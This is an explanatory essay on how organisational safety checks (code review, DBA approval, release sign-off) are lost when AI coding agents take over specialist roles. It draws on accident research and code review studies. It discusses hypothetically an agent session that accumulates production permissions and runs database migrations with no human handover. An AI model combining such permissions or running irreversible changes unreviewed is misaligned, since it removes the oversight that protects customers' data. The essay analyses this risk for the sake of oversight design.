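# Loss of organizational safety checks when AI agents take over specialist roles in software teams

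## The path of a software change and the people who used to approve it

Software delivery turns a request for new behaviour into code that runs in production, the live system that customers use. In most organisations above a certain size, several specialists handled this work in turn, and each of them could hold a change back. Colleagues reviewed the code. A database administrator (DBA), who is responsible for a database's structure, speed, access and recovery, approved changes to the data. Operations staff, who run the live system, agreed to the release. Each of these people was a safety layer, which is any person, rule or mechanism that can stop an error before it causes harm.

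Companies are giving more of these steps to coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files, run commands and tests, and continue until they judge a task finished. Whether an agent can take over a specialist's approval depends on what that approval did, and job descriptions usually cover only part of that.

### One change, from request to monitoring

Suppose an online shop sends all its order emails in English and wants to send them in each customer's preferred language. The shop stores customer records in a database table, with one row per customer and one column per fact, such as name, address or email. The change adds a column for the preferred language, along with code that fills the column from the account page and reads it before an email goes out.

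The change begins as a request in the backlog, the list of work the team has not yet started. A product manager, who decides what the team builds and in what order, could stop it there by ranking it below everything else. Harjot Gill, who heads the code review vendor CodeRabbit, told Kerner (2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*) that product managers sifted the backlog because engineers' time was expensive. Gill thinks this check is gone, since anyone can now get from an idea to code.

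Next a developer writes the change on a branch, a separate version of the shared code that she can alter without affecting anyone else. She writes a migration, a script that changes the structure or contents of a live database, to add the column. She edits the account page and the email code, and writes tests, small programs that run the new code and check that it behaves as she expects. She can also stop the change herself, for instance if she discovers that the billing system already stores a language for every customer and the shop does not need the column.

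When she is satisfied, she opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before anyone merges it into the shared code from which the team releases software. Servers run the tests automatically, and on most teams a failure blocks the merge. Then colleagues read the code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes modern code review as informal, lightweight and asynchronous, with one or more developers inspecting a peer's proposal in their own time. A reviewer of this change might ask what language the email code will choose for the customers already in the table, who have never stated one. Many teams configure their repository, the shared store of code and its history, so that nobody can merge without at least one approval.

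In a company that runs its migrations separately, merging code doesn't change the live database. Someone still has to run the migration. If the new email code reaches production before the column exists, attempts to read the column fail and the order emails stop. Where a company had a DBA, the DBA decided whether and when to run the script. Many smaller companies never had one, so a senior developer ran it. McCurdy, in *AI Agents Are Building Databases. Who's Governing the Changes?*, recalls decades in which tickets, meetings, change windows (agreed hours for risky work) and a small number of people controlled such changes. DBmaestro's *Agentic Database DevOps* describes a similar process, in which a DBA reviewed a developer's change and a release manager then chose when to release it. McCurdy works for Liquibase, and both firms sell tools for managing database changes, so they have a commercial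 interest in how they describe the past. Both nevertheless concede that the old process, though slow, worked.

Release, which puts the new code into production, needed sign-off from operations, the people who run the live system. They could refuse, for example because a big sale was starting the next day, or insist on a staged rollout, in which the change goes to a small share of machines or users first and reaches more only if nothing breaks. Some companies added separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both make and approve the same sensitive change. A writer on SQLServerCentral, a site for database professionals, explains that people inevitably make mistakes and that dividing roles limits how far each one spreads.

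After the release, an on-call engineer watches error rates and complaints and can reverse the change. Restoring the old email code may take minutes, but removing the column also deletes every preference customers have entered since the release.

### Official purposes and implicit checks

On paper, each approver answered a narrow question. The code reviewer judged whether the code was correct and readable, the DBA whether the migration was safe for the database, and operations whether the live system could handle the change at that time. An implicit check is a protection that a role provided in practice, although no document assigned it to that role.

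Code review is officially meant to have a second person check a change, while the DBA's approval provided that check as a by-product. To judge the migration, the DBA had to find out what the column was for, and might then notice that it accepts any text even though the email system has templates in only four languages. Because the same protection can be official in one role and implicit in another, a list of official duties will omit some of the protections a role provided.

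Approvers also remembered past failures. Suppose a nightly export to the accounting department broke the last time someone added a column to the customer table. The export belongs to another team, and the shop's tests do not cover it, but a DBA who spent a weekend repairing it will ask about it when someone proposes another column. Review also spread this kind of knowledge. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes that teams absorbed how their system fit together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Osmani calls it a "happy accident" that reviewers could keep up, because reading a change took a senior colleague less time than writing it took a junior one.

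Delay also gave people time to raise problems. If a migration had to wait two days for Thursday's change window, the developer might hear about the accounting export in that time, and the support team could object that it had nobody to answer replies in Polish. Much of the waiting prevented no harm, and the company probably chose the window for another reason, such as low traffic on Thursday nights.

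An approver could also refuse a change for a reason that no rule listed. An automated test blocks only the errors that somebody thought to test for, but a DBA could say that the change felt wrong and ask for a week's delay. Saying no was easier because the DBA often had a different manager from the developer and no deadline that depended on the language feature.

Finally, an approval attached a person's name to the result. If the emails stopped, the company knew whom to ask, and the approver knew in advance that they would be asked. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a way to distribute responsibility within a team, and notes that a company can delegate the evaluation to tools that cannot bear responsibility. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described a shared sense of responsibility that bound them to the team when peers gave the feedback. When a large language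 model gave it, they felt answerable to their own professional standards and no longer to their peers.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent works across a whole project towards a goal, whereas the inline code assistants that preceded it see only the file the developer has open. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one widely used agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, repeating these steps until the task is complete, sometimes over dozens of actions. The user can interrupt at any point. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent in the simplest kind of session stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information.

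An agent given the request about order emails would search the project for the email code, read the definition of the customer table, write the migration, edit the account page and run the tests. If a test failed, it would read the error message, correct the code and run the tests again.

What an agent can do depends on where it runs. Claude Code can execute any command its user could type. On a laptop with a password for the production database, that includes running the migration. A colleague's pull request stays a proposal until someone merges it, but an agent can install software, alter files or execute commands while preparing one. To prevent this, the team has to confine the agent to a sufficiently strict sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can access). *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* identifies these actions as a concern that has no counterpart in peer review.

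Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edits. No such copy exists for databases or deployments, so there the user depends on permission settings. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking a person.

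Agents now write a large part of new code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they reported that about 47% of their previous month's code was written entirely by agents and about 27% without any AI help. These are self-reports in broad bands, and the averages for the survey's three categories add up to more than 100%. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, counts pull requests instead. More than 40% of those in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request may contain one line or several thousand, so the share of pull requests can't be converted into a share of code.

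### Three ways to divide the work

Under *human approval*, an agent writes code and a person approves it. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, fits this pattern by default. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that where a repository requires approvals, the requester's own approval does not count, so another reviewer must approve the change. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent can push code only to branches with a reserved prefix, and that the repository's required checks still apply. A person also had to click a button before automated workflows ran on the agent's changes, because those workflows may have access to secrets, but since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn this requirement off. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges the risk but explains that waiting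 for the click delays finding out whether the tests pass. Google reports the same basic arrangement on a larger scale. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), AI generated 75% of the company's new code as of April 2026, subject to engineers' approval.

Under *review by exception*, one agent writes the code, another reviews it, and people see only what a rule or the reviewing agent passes to them. Gill told Kerner that most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip review until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payments, authorization rules, database schemas and migrations to an engineer who owns the area. A person would therefore see the shop's new database column, but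 if the agent split the work into two pull requests, the email code could ship without a person reading it.

Under *agent release*, agents write, review and release the code, while people set the goal beforehand and handle problems afterwards. Osmani describes a developer, Kun Chen, who works in a way close to this. Chen works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships around 40 pull requests a day. He has largely stopped reading the code. He writes detailed plans before the agents start, an automated gate checks the result before it merges, and he steps in when an agent gets stuck. Some companies have also ended human review.

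For the shop's change, the person or system able to say no would differ as follows.

| Point in the path | Human approval | Review by exception | Agent release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the email code | A colleague | A second agent, and a colleague if something triggers a flag | A second agent |
| Migration | The DBA or another owner of the table | The owner, if the rules send migrations to a person | An agent |
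| Release | Operations staff | An automatic rule, and operations staff for flagged changes | An agent |
| After release | The engineer on call | The engineer on call | The engineer on call, if the monitoring raises an alarm |

Many organisations use both human and agent review. In a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported by Kerner, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote, so the two groups must overlap. Asked who answers for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% chose the person who requested it and 14% chose the person who approved it, although the scenario contains no human approver.

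### One session in place of several roles

Software teams have long automated single steps. Servers took over running tests, and scripts took over copying files to production, while people kept their roles in the steps before and after. If a script runs a database migration, the database administrator can still read the script first, and it does the same thing every time.

A single agent session can write the migration, write its tests, run it and deploy the code that depends on it. Even if the agent does each task as well as the specialist, the result can differ because there are no handovers between tasks. At each handover, someone who had not written the change had to form their own understanding of the customer table. If an agent misunderstands the table, its code, tests and migration may all contain the same mistake. DBmaestro describes a case in which the agent infers the database's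 structure from code and earlier prompts, but urgent fixes have since changed the real structure. The code is valid and the tests pass, but no step checks the agent's assumption against production.

Permissions accumulate in the same way. The developer's account could not alter the production database, and the database administrator had no reason to edit the email code. An agent session that does both jobs needs both sets of permissions, a combination that separation of duties is meant to prevent. The time between writing the migration and running it can also shrink from several days to seconds.

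When a long session nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. If a developer warns about the accounting export at the start, the agent may no longer have that warning when it reaches the migration, unless she has put it in the project's permanent instruction file.

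Developers working alone filled every role long before there were agents, and Osmani remarks that spreading knowledge across the team has no meaning for them. But in a company that had divided the roles among several people, a single agent session can combine them again without anyone having decided to remove an approval. The company can restore a handover by giving the review to a separate session with its own instructions and narrower permissions, or by withholding the production password from the agent so that a person has to run the migration.

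## What safety research says about layers of checks

Nuclear plants, airlines and chemical works have long relied on several layers of safety checks, and researchers have spent more than forty years studying how accidents happen despite them. These researchers disagree about what an additional check is worth, and so about what a company loses when it removes one. The main theories are decades older than coding agents, so applying them to a software team takes some inference.

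### Perrow and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it as a book in 1984. He argued that systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone in them works well. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of work, in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast for people to intervene. Perrow borrowed the term from mechanics, where it means there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two items (Perrow's book, quoted in *when accidents are normal*).

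Four things went wrong at the same time at Three Mile Island. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer, who arrived about two hours into the accident, with the insight that saved the rest.

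He calls this a system accident and separates it from the much commoner accident in which a single component fails and better care would have prevented it. "Normal" refers to the cause, which lies in the system's design. System accidents are rare. Perrow's chart sorts organisations and technologies by the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
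| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, engineers can see what is happening but can't stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find another teacher or postpone a bad decision.

While it is running, a modern cloud service, such as the system behind the online shop, is both complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's terms, like a nuclear plant. It has several of his marks of complexity. Its subsystems are interconnected, and one fault can reach several of them through a shared connection, such as the customer table that the shop's checkout, account page and order emails all depend on. It has feedback loops, because programs that automatically retry failed requests can overload the service that is already failing. Its engineers have only indirect information, from graphs and logs. The coupling is tight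 because a customer's request fails if it isn't answered within seconds, and because a faulty shared setting can reach every server before anyone reads an alarm. Buffers such as spare servers and queues exist only where somebody designed them in, which Perrow also counts as a mark of tight coupling.

The process for changing the service was more loosely coupled. A migration could wait until Thursday, the team could reorder the steps, and a senior developer could stand in for the DBA. By Perrow's criteria, the old change process was closer to the university. If a single agent session handles all the steps within a minute, the change process becomes about as tightly coupled as the service it alters. Coupling can also be loosened. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and a staged rollout similarly loosens coupling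 in software.

### Latent failures and drift

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which lie dormant until something triggers them. Every defence has gaps, and an accident happens when what Reason called a "trajectory of opportunity" passes through gaps in all the defences. People now call this the Swiss cheese model. In the shop, the accounting export that no test covers is a latent failure, and the new column is the trigger. A DBA who remembers the last breakage closes that gap.

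Reason supported the argument with an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which had 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8% of these causes. Most of the rest came from maintenance work or decisions by managers and the wider organisation. If software resembles nuclear power in this respect, an investigation of a destroyed database table should spend less time on the agent's last command than on the earlier decision to let that command run unreviewed. Reason also argued that the more defences a system has, the harder it becomes for the people in charge to see what is going on inside it.

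Gaps can also widen over the years. In a 1997 model by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, managers press for lower costs, staff look for ways to reduce their workload, and both pressures push everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) follow Rasmussen in arguing that this decline is systematic, because people are optimising under pressure, so an organisation could predict it and perhaps control it. They add that accidents seldom follow a cut in safety work immediately. The quiet period creates false confidence, which encourages the next cut. A company might let agents merge changes to help texts without review, then changes to tests, then small changes to the email code, and find each time that nothing went wrong.

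Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied how people come to accept such steps as ordinary. She examined the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had seen hot gas damage these seals on earlier flights and had gradually reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers who approved the launch broke no rules. The engineers who warned them lacked the data that the rules required, so the warning did not count. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan objects that this doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time to gather the data. Even so, Vaughan's case shows that it matters who bears the burden of proof. A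 DBA who can delay a migration because it feels wrong has more power to protect the database than one who must first demonstrate the danger.

### Leveson and safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the assumption, which she finds in most accident research, that an accident requires something to fail. Dulac and colleagues illustrate her view with the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both worked correctly. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its engineers had specified, and shut down the engines too early.

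In Leveson's STAMP model, safety is a matter of control. A system's designers set constraints, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, and controllers, who may be people or machines, keep the system within them. A controller needs a way to act, feedback about the system's current state, and a sufficiently accurate model of the system. In these terms, a DBA enforced the constraint that no migration may destroy data the shop cannot restore. The agent in DBmaestro's example could act, but its model of the database was outdated.

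One of Leveson's cases closely resembles the removal of an approver. Ontario closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, and private laboratories took over the tests. Nobody required them to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials and utility managers lost the information they needed to oversee the water supply. This contributed to an outbreak in the town of Walkerton that made 2,400 people ill and killed seven.

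### High-reliability organisations

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied how some organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how a carrier crew prepares the cables that stop a landing aircraft. The crew must set four separate engines for each aircraft's weight and speed, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings are called out. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million individual settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues credit the overlapping checks and the crew's familiarity with each other's jobs. They also report that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck must halt flight operations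 if something is wrong, and is not penalised for a mistaken halt.

Weick argued in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987) that people's skills and viewpoints must be varied enough to match the complexity of the technology they run. According to Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), the high reliability school believes that a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses, which is more plausible than assuming that individuals are perfectly rational.

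Sagan compared the two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, applying both to accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. Perrow, who is hardly neutral, reports that high-reliability theory fared worse, because training had often been ineffective and the interests of rival groups had prevented the military from learning from its accidents. But *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone could reasonably have expected, which partly supports both theories.

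Dulac and colleagues think the two schools were largely studying different things. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert an aircraft, and air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Both systems are therefore loosely coupled, and their good records fit Perrow's theory. The sailor's authority is also narrower than it sounds, because he can stop a landing but not order one.

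High-reliability research predicts more accidents at a company that removes its DBA, because the company loses an experienced observer who understood neighbouring jobs and could stop the work. It also implies that giving other people the same knowledge and the same right to stop the work would be a remedy. In Perrow's theory, the outcome depends on how the system changes. If migrations now run in seconds, the system is more tightly coupled, and a small error can spread further before anyone reacts. But if the system was already complex and tightly coupled, Perrow would expect some accidents even with the DBA in place.

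Perrow's theory can also support removing an approval step. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that safeguards add complexity, which may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues recount that at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. An approval step can have comparable effects in software. Migrations accumulate while they wait for the DBA, and on Thursday six of them run together and interact. Removing the step takes away both a defence and some complexity, but replacing the DBA with two reviewing agents, an automated gate and a list of exceptions may well add more complexity than the DBA did. Perrow mentions that researchers have measured both properties in his theory, interactive complexity and tight coupling,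 in chemical plants. A company without such measurements of its own systems could cite the theory to justify either keeping or removing the step.

### How an extra check can backfire

The usual argument for adding checks is that each independent check makes it less likely that all of them will fail. Farnam Street repeats an example by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor in which each of a car's brake circuits has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the circuits are independent, the chance of losing all of them is one in a hundred with two circuits and one in a thousand with three.

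Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this reasoning can mislead when the redundant parts are people. The article appeared after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when experts were urging the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan identified three ways that adding guards can backfire.

The most technical of these is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safety layers at once. Sagan illustrates it with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, destroy all the other engines. If each engine has Bendor's one-in-ten chance of failure and the aircraft can fly on any single engine, the chance of a crash is 10% with one engine, about 8% with two and about 11.5% with three. The third engine raises the risk because each added engine is another possible source of fire.

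A reviewer who only reads code cannot directly cause harm, but if three reviewers share a blind spot, the second and third add no protection against that error. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states the limit in such cases: no amount of redundancy can bring the total probability of failure below that of the common cause. A company can measure how far its reviewers share blind spots. A reviewing agent that is also allowed to edit files or run commands can cause harm of its own.

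Sagan's next mechanism is shirking, where people check less carefully because they expect others to check as well. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking explains the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet its switches were apparently upside down. It is equally possible that none of those reviews covered the switches.

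People may also take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan interprets the Challenger launch this way. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the booster rockets, had supported a delay but changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a second O-ring, though the cold had stiffened both rings. A software team takes a similar risk if it starts merging larger changes because an automated reviewer will look at them. Norman also warns that conscientious employees get around any check that keeps them from their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

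The size of these effects is an open question. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that Sagan had no data on it and that the results depend on the assumed formula. In Sagan's model of shirking, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force never collapses, and at 5% it soon becomes almost fully effective as guards are added. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Common-cause failure made security worse and shirking aggravated it, while extra risk-taking did not backfire by itself. Because the simulation works out the consequences of its assumptions, it can't establish how large the effects really are. Bunn proposed measuring guard forces of different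 sizes in exercises with mock attackers. Software teams can run a similar test with little effort by planting known errors, called seeded defects, to see whether a check finds them.

### From nuclear plants to software

Much of this research concerns systems in which serious accidents kill people and cannot be undone. Most software changes can do less harm, and the team can usually reverse them quickly and learn from any failure. Reason observed that managers favour production over safety partly because feedback about safety is rare and often misleading. A software team gets such feedback every week. When a change is easy to reverse, a fast reversal can provide much of the protection that an approval would, and the theories give little reason to require a person to approve every spelling correction.

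Perrow came to think that computer systems were less fragile than he had feared. Many failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He also credited widespread repairs beforehand and everyone's watching for failures.

The comparison with nuclear plants holds better for changes that nobody can reverse, such as deleting customers' data, publishing a password or sending money to the wrong account. A company's good record on everyday failures is weak evidence that it will avoid these mistakes. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. Each time, the other conditions for a catastrophe happened to be absent. A company that has run migrations without a database administrator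 for a year may have been lucky in the same way.

Rare errors also turn up more often when a team merges changes faster. Suppose one change in 5,000 would destroy data beyond recovery. A team that merges five changes each working day would merge one of these about every four years. At 40 a day, the rate at which Kun Chen ships pull requests, it would merge two a year.

In one respect, the theory of layered checks fits software less well than it fits a power plant. Redundancy works best against random faults, such as a pump that wears out while its twin keeps running, but Dulac and colleagues note that most accidents involving software come from a misunderstanding of what the software should do. A second server running the same code will repeat the error. *Redundancy Does Not Result in Resiliency* (2017), an essay by a network engineer, explains that a badly built hardware backup can make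 a network less robust than no backup, and that its owners won't know whether theirs helps or harms until they test it under stress.

### Four questions for an assessor

Despite their disagreements, these researchers suggest examining much the same things in a check, whether a person or an agent carries it out.

A check should be independent, so that whatever misled the person or agent who made a change does not also mislead the checker. A second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same outdated description of the customer table is barely independent, and the same is true of a colleague who reads only the first agent's summary. The newcomer at Three Mile Island helped because he had not spent two hours interpreting the same instruments as the operators.

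A check has to happen while someone can still prevent the harm, and that deadline differs between parts of the same change. An alarm after release is early enough for broken email code. A check on a migration that deletes a column has to happen before the command runs, unless the company has a backup that it has shown it can restore.

A checker must be able to stop work by objecting, which rules out a reviewer whose comments the author may ignore. The checker must also be able to object without being penalized. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can halt a landing because the Navy does not punish a wrong call. An engineer whose manager counts merged pull requests has the same formal power to stop work but will probably use it less.

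A checker needs accurate, current knowledge of the production system, including latent failures that no document lists. Cook (1998) argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that people continuously create safety through the ordinary work of keeping a system within tolerable limits. That work also keeps their knowledge current, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation can deprive them of this practice. An assessor can test the DBA's proposed replacement for such knowledge by asking what else reads the customer table and checking whether the answer includes the accounting export.

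## What code review checked

Researchers have been able to measure code review because reviewers' comments, votes and delays stay on record, unlike a conversation at the DBA's desk. Most of their evidence comes from the years before coding agents, when both the author and the reviewer of a change were people.

### What a competent reviewer does

The reviewer of the shop's language change starts with the pull request's description, because he can't judge the code without knowing what it is for. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects and surveyed 64 developers. The developers valued a stated purpose and an explanation of the code because these preserve the reasons for a change. *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells* (Doğan and Tüzün, 2022) examined 226,292 merged changes in eight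 open-source projects and classed about a third as missing context, meaning they had no link to the underlying issue and no adequate explanation.

Next, the reviewer looks at the design, which Google's guide for reviewers, *What to look for in a code review*, ranks above everything else. Under the guide, reviewers check whether the change belongs in this codebase, fits the rest of the system and is being added at a good time. A reviewer who has worked on billing would point out that the billing system already stores a language for every customer. The guide also covers whether the code could be simpler and whether its tests are well designed.

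The reviewer then looks for missing cases. Review tools show the lines that the author added or removed, so he has to imagine any case she forgot. For example, he might ask what a customer who chose Polish receives if the shop has no Polish template.

A code reviewer also asks why a change was made. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched developers and testers at Microsoft review code and then interviewed them. Many said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and one senior developer said the hardest part was understanding the reason for it. To understand a change, reviewers read the description, ran the code or sent emails, and in 20% to 40% of cases they went to talk to the author.

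Finally, the reviewer approves the change, asks for revisions or rejects it. In Gerrit, a widely used review tool, reviewers give a positive or negative score of one or two points, depending on how confident they are. A team can set Gerrit to merge a change only after it receives positive scores from both a reviewer and whoever ran the tests, according to *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014). Other tools gave reviewers less power. Microsoft's CodeFlow let authors merge changes without approval, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), so whether an objection stopped a merge depended on the team's customs.

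### From inspection meetings to comments on a screen

Michael Fagan formalised code review at IBM in 1976 as code inspection. An inspection had six stages: planning, an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework by the author and a follow-up. At the meeting, the author and the reviewers sat in one room and went through the code line by line, looking for defects. Researchers broadly agree that inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to arrange. Bacchelli and Bird cite a finding that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took.

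Lightweight code review no longer requires a meeting. At Google, one reviewer usually reads a small change and comments in a web tool. Doğan and Tüzün cite a median of 24 changed lines per review, with fewer than ten files in 90% of reviews. The median review at Google took a few hours, compared with 15 to 21 hours at Microsoft, at the chip maker AMD and in the Chrome and Android projects.

The inspection meeting also guaranteed some effort. McIntosh and colleagues point out that inspections set aside time for preparation and encouraged reviewers to follow a checklist, and that lightweight review requires neither. The minutes of an inspection meeting were evidence that several people had spent an hour on the code, but someone can approve a change in a review tool without reading it.

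The aim of review changed too. The early employee who introduced review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main motive was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. The researchers also interviewed 12 staff, surveyed 44 engineers and analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes. In *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"* (2019), Zhang lists readability first among the purposes they found, followed by education, maintaining norms, gatekeeping and accident prevention.

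### What reviewers commented on

Developers at Microsoft still expected review to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and 44% of each group named defects as the main reason for reviewing. Before the surveys, they had sorted 570 comments by subject, from 200 review discussions across dozens of products. Improvements to the code, such as clearer names or the removal of unused lines, accounted for 29%. The next largest group was questions and answers about what the change did and why. Defects made up 14%, or 78 comments. Most of these were about small logic errors, while six were about high-level problems and five were about security.

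The sample probably undercounts defects because it included only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying, the sample excluded the exchange.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar figures from Microsoft. About 15% of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned long-term maintainability. Developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and the median change waited about 24 hours for all its approvals. The paper's argument was narrower than its title. It argued that reviews often miss the defects that should block a change, and that companies should use review more selectively.

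Entropic Thoughts' reply, *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. Suppose each review contains four comments and 15% of all comments concern defects. If those comments are distributed at random, about 48% of reviews contain at least one, slightly below the essay's figure of more than half. A reviewer who finds every bug but also comments often on naming would still have a low percentage. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to Bacchelli and Bird's 14%. Comment counts don't show how many defects reviewers missed, so to calculate a detection rate, researchers would need another method, such as seeding the code with known defects.

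Entropic Thoughts cites a 2003 book's figure that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. It also cites a 2010 figure that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing, when reading fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes. The 2003 figure is older than the lightweight tools that the Microsoft studies examined, so it may describe more thorough reading than most pull requests receive.

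Reviewers gave more useful comments on code they knew. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers judged only 33% of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% of programmers said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, and many described that feedback as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. The share of useful comments also fell in reviews of 20 or more files.

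### Whether reviewed code had fewer defects

McIntosh and colleagues instead examined defects after release, using four releases of three open-source systems: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, or directory of code, they measured coverage (the share of changes that anyone had reviewed) and participation (how much reviewers engaged with those changes). They then counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Large, complicated and frequently changed components have more defects anyway, so the statistical models adjusted for these differences.

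Low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation with up to five. Coverage helped explain the number of defects in only two of the four releases, which suggests that having a reviewer mattered less than what the reviewer did. In a later version of the study, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh and colleagues also examined reviewers' expertise and found that it too was linked to quality. Doğan and Tüzün cite research by Thompson and Wagner on 3,126 GitHub projects, in which high coverage and participation were associated with fewer later bugs, including security bugs.

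These are correlations. A team that reviews a component carelessly may also test it carelessly, and the adjustments would not fully remove that effect. Evidence on the structure of code points the other way. *Do code reviews lead to fewer code smells?* (2024) found little or no correlation between poor reviewing habits and code smells, which are signs of bad structure such as duplicated code. Both the researchers and the developers in their focus groups had expected one, and the developers still believed that review made software easier to maintain.

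### Approval without comment

In many projects, approval was close to a formality. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, studied a sample of pull requests from five large projects and found that 64.7% had gone through review without a comment. "LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", the usual phrase for approving a change without close scrutiny. They also read a selection of reviews by hand and judged superficial reviewing to be 3.5 times as frequent in reviews without comments as in those with them.

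However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have checked it. One developer told Doğan and Tüzün that he sometimes finds nothing wrong with a change and approves it at once, which is the right response to a correct two-line fix. Gön and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often teams had to reopen the issues that the changes were meant to resolve. This is some evidence that silent approvals did little harm, though the reopening rate measures only whether fixes failed, not whether they broke something else.

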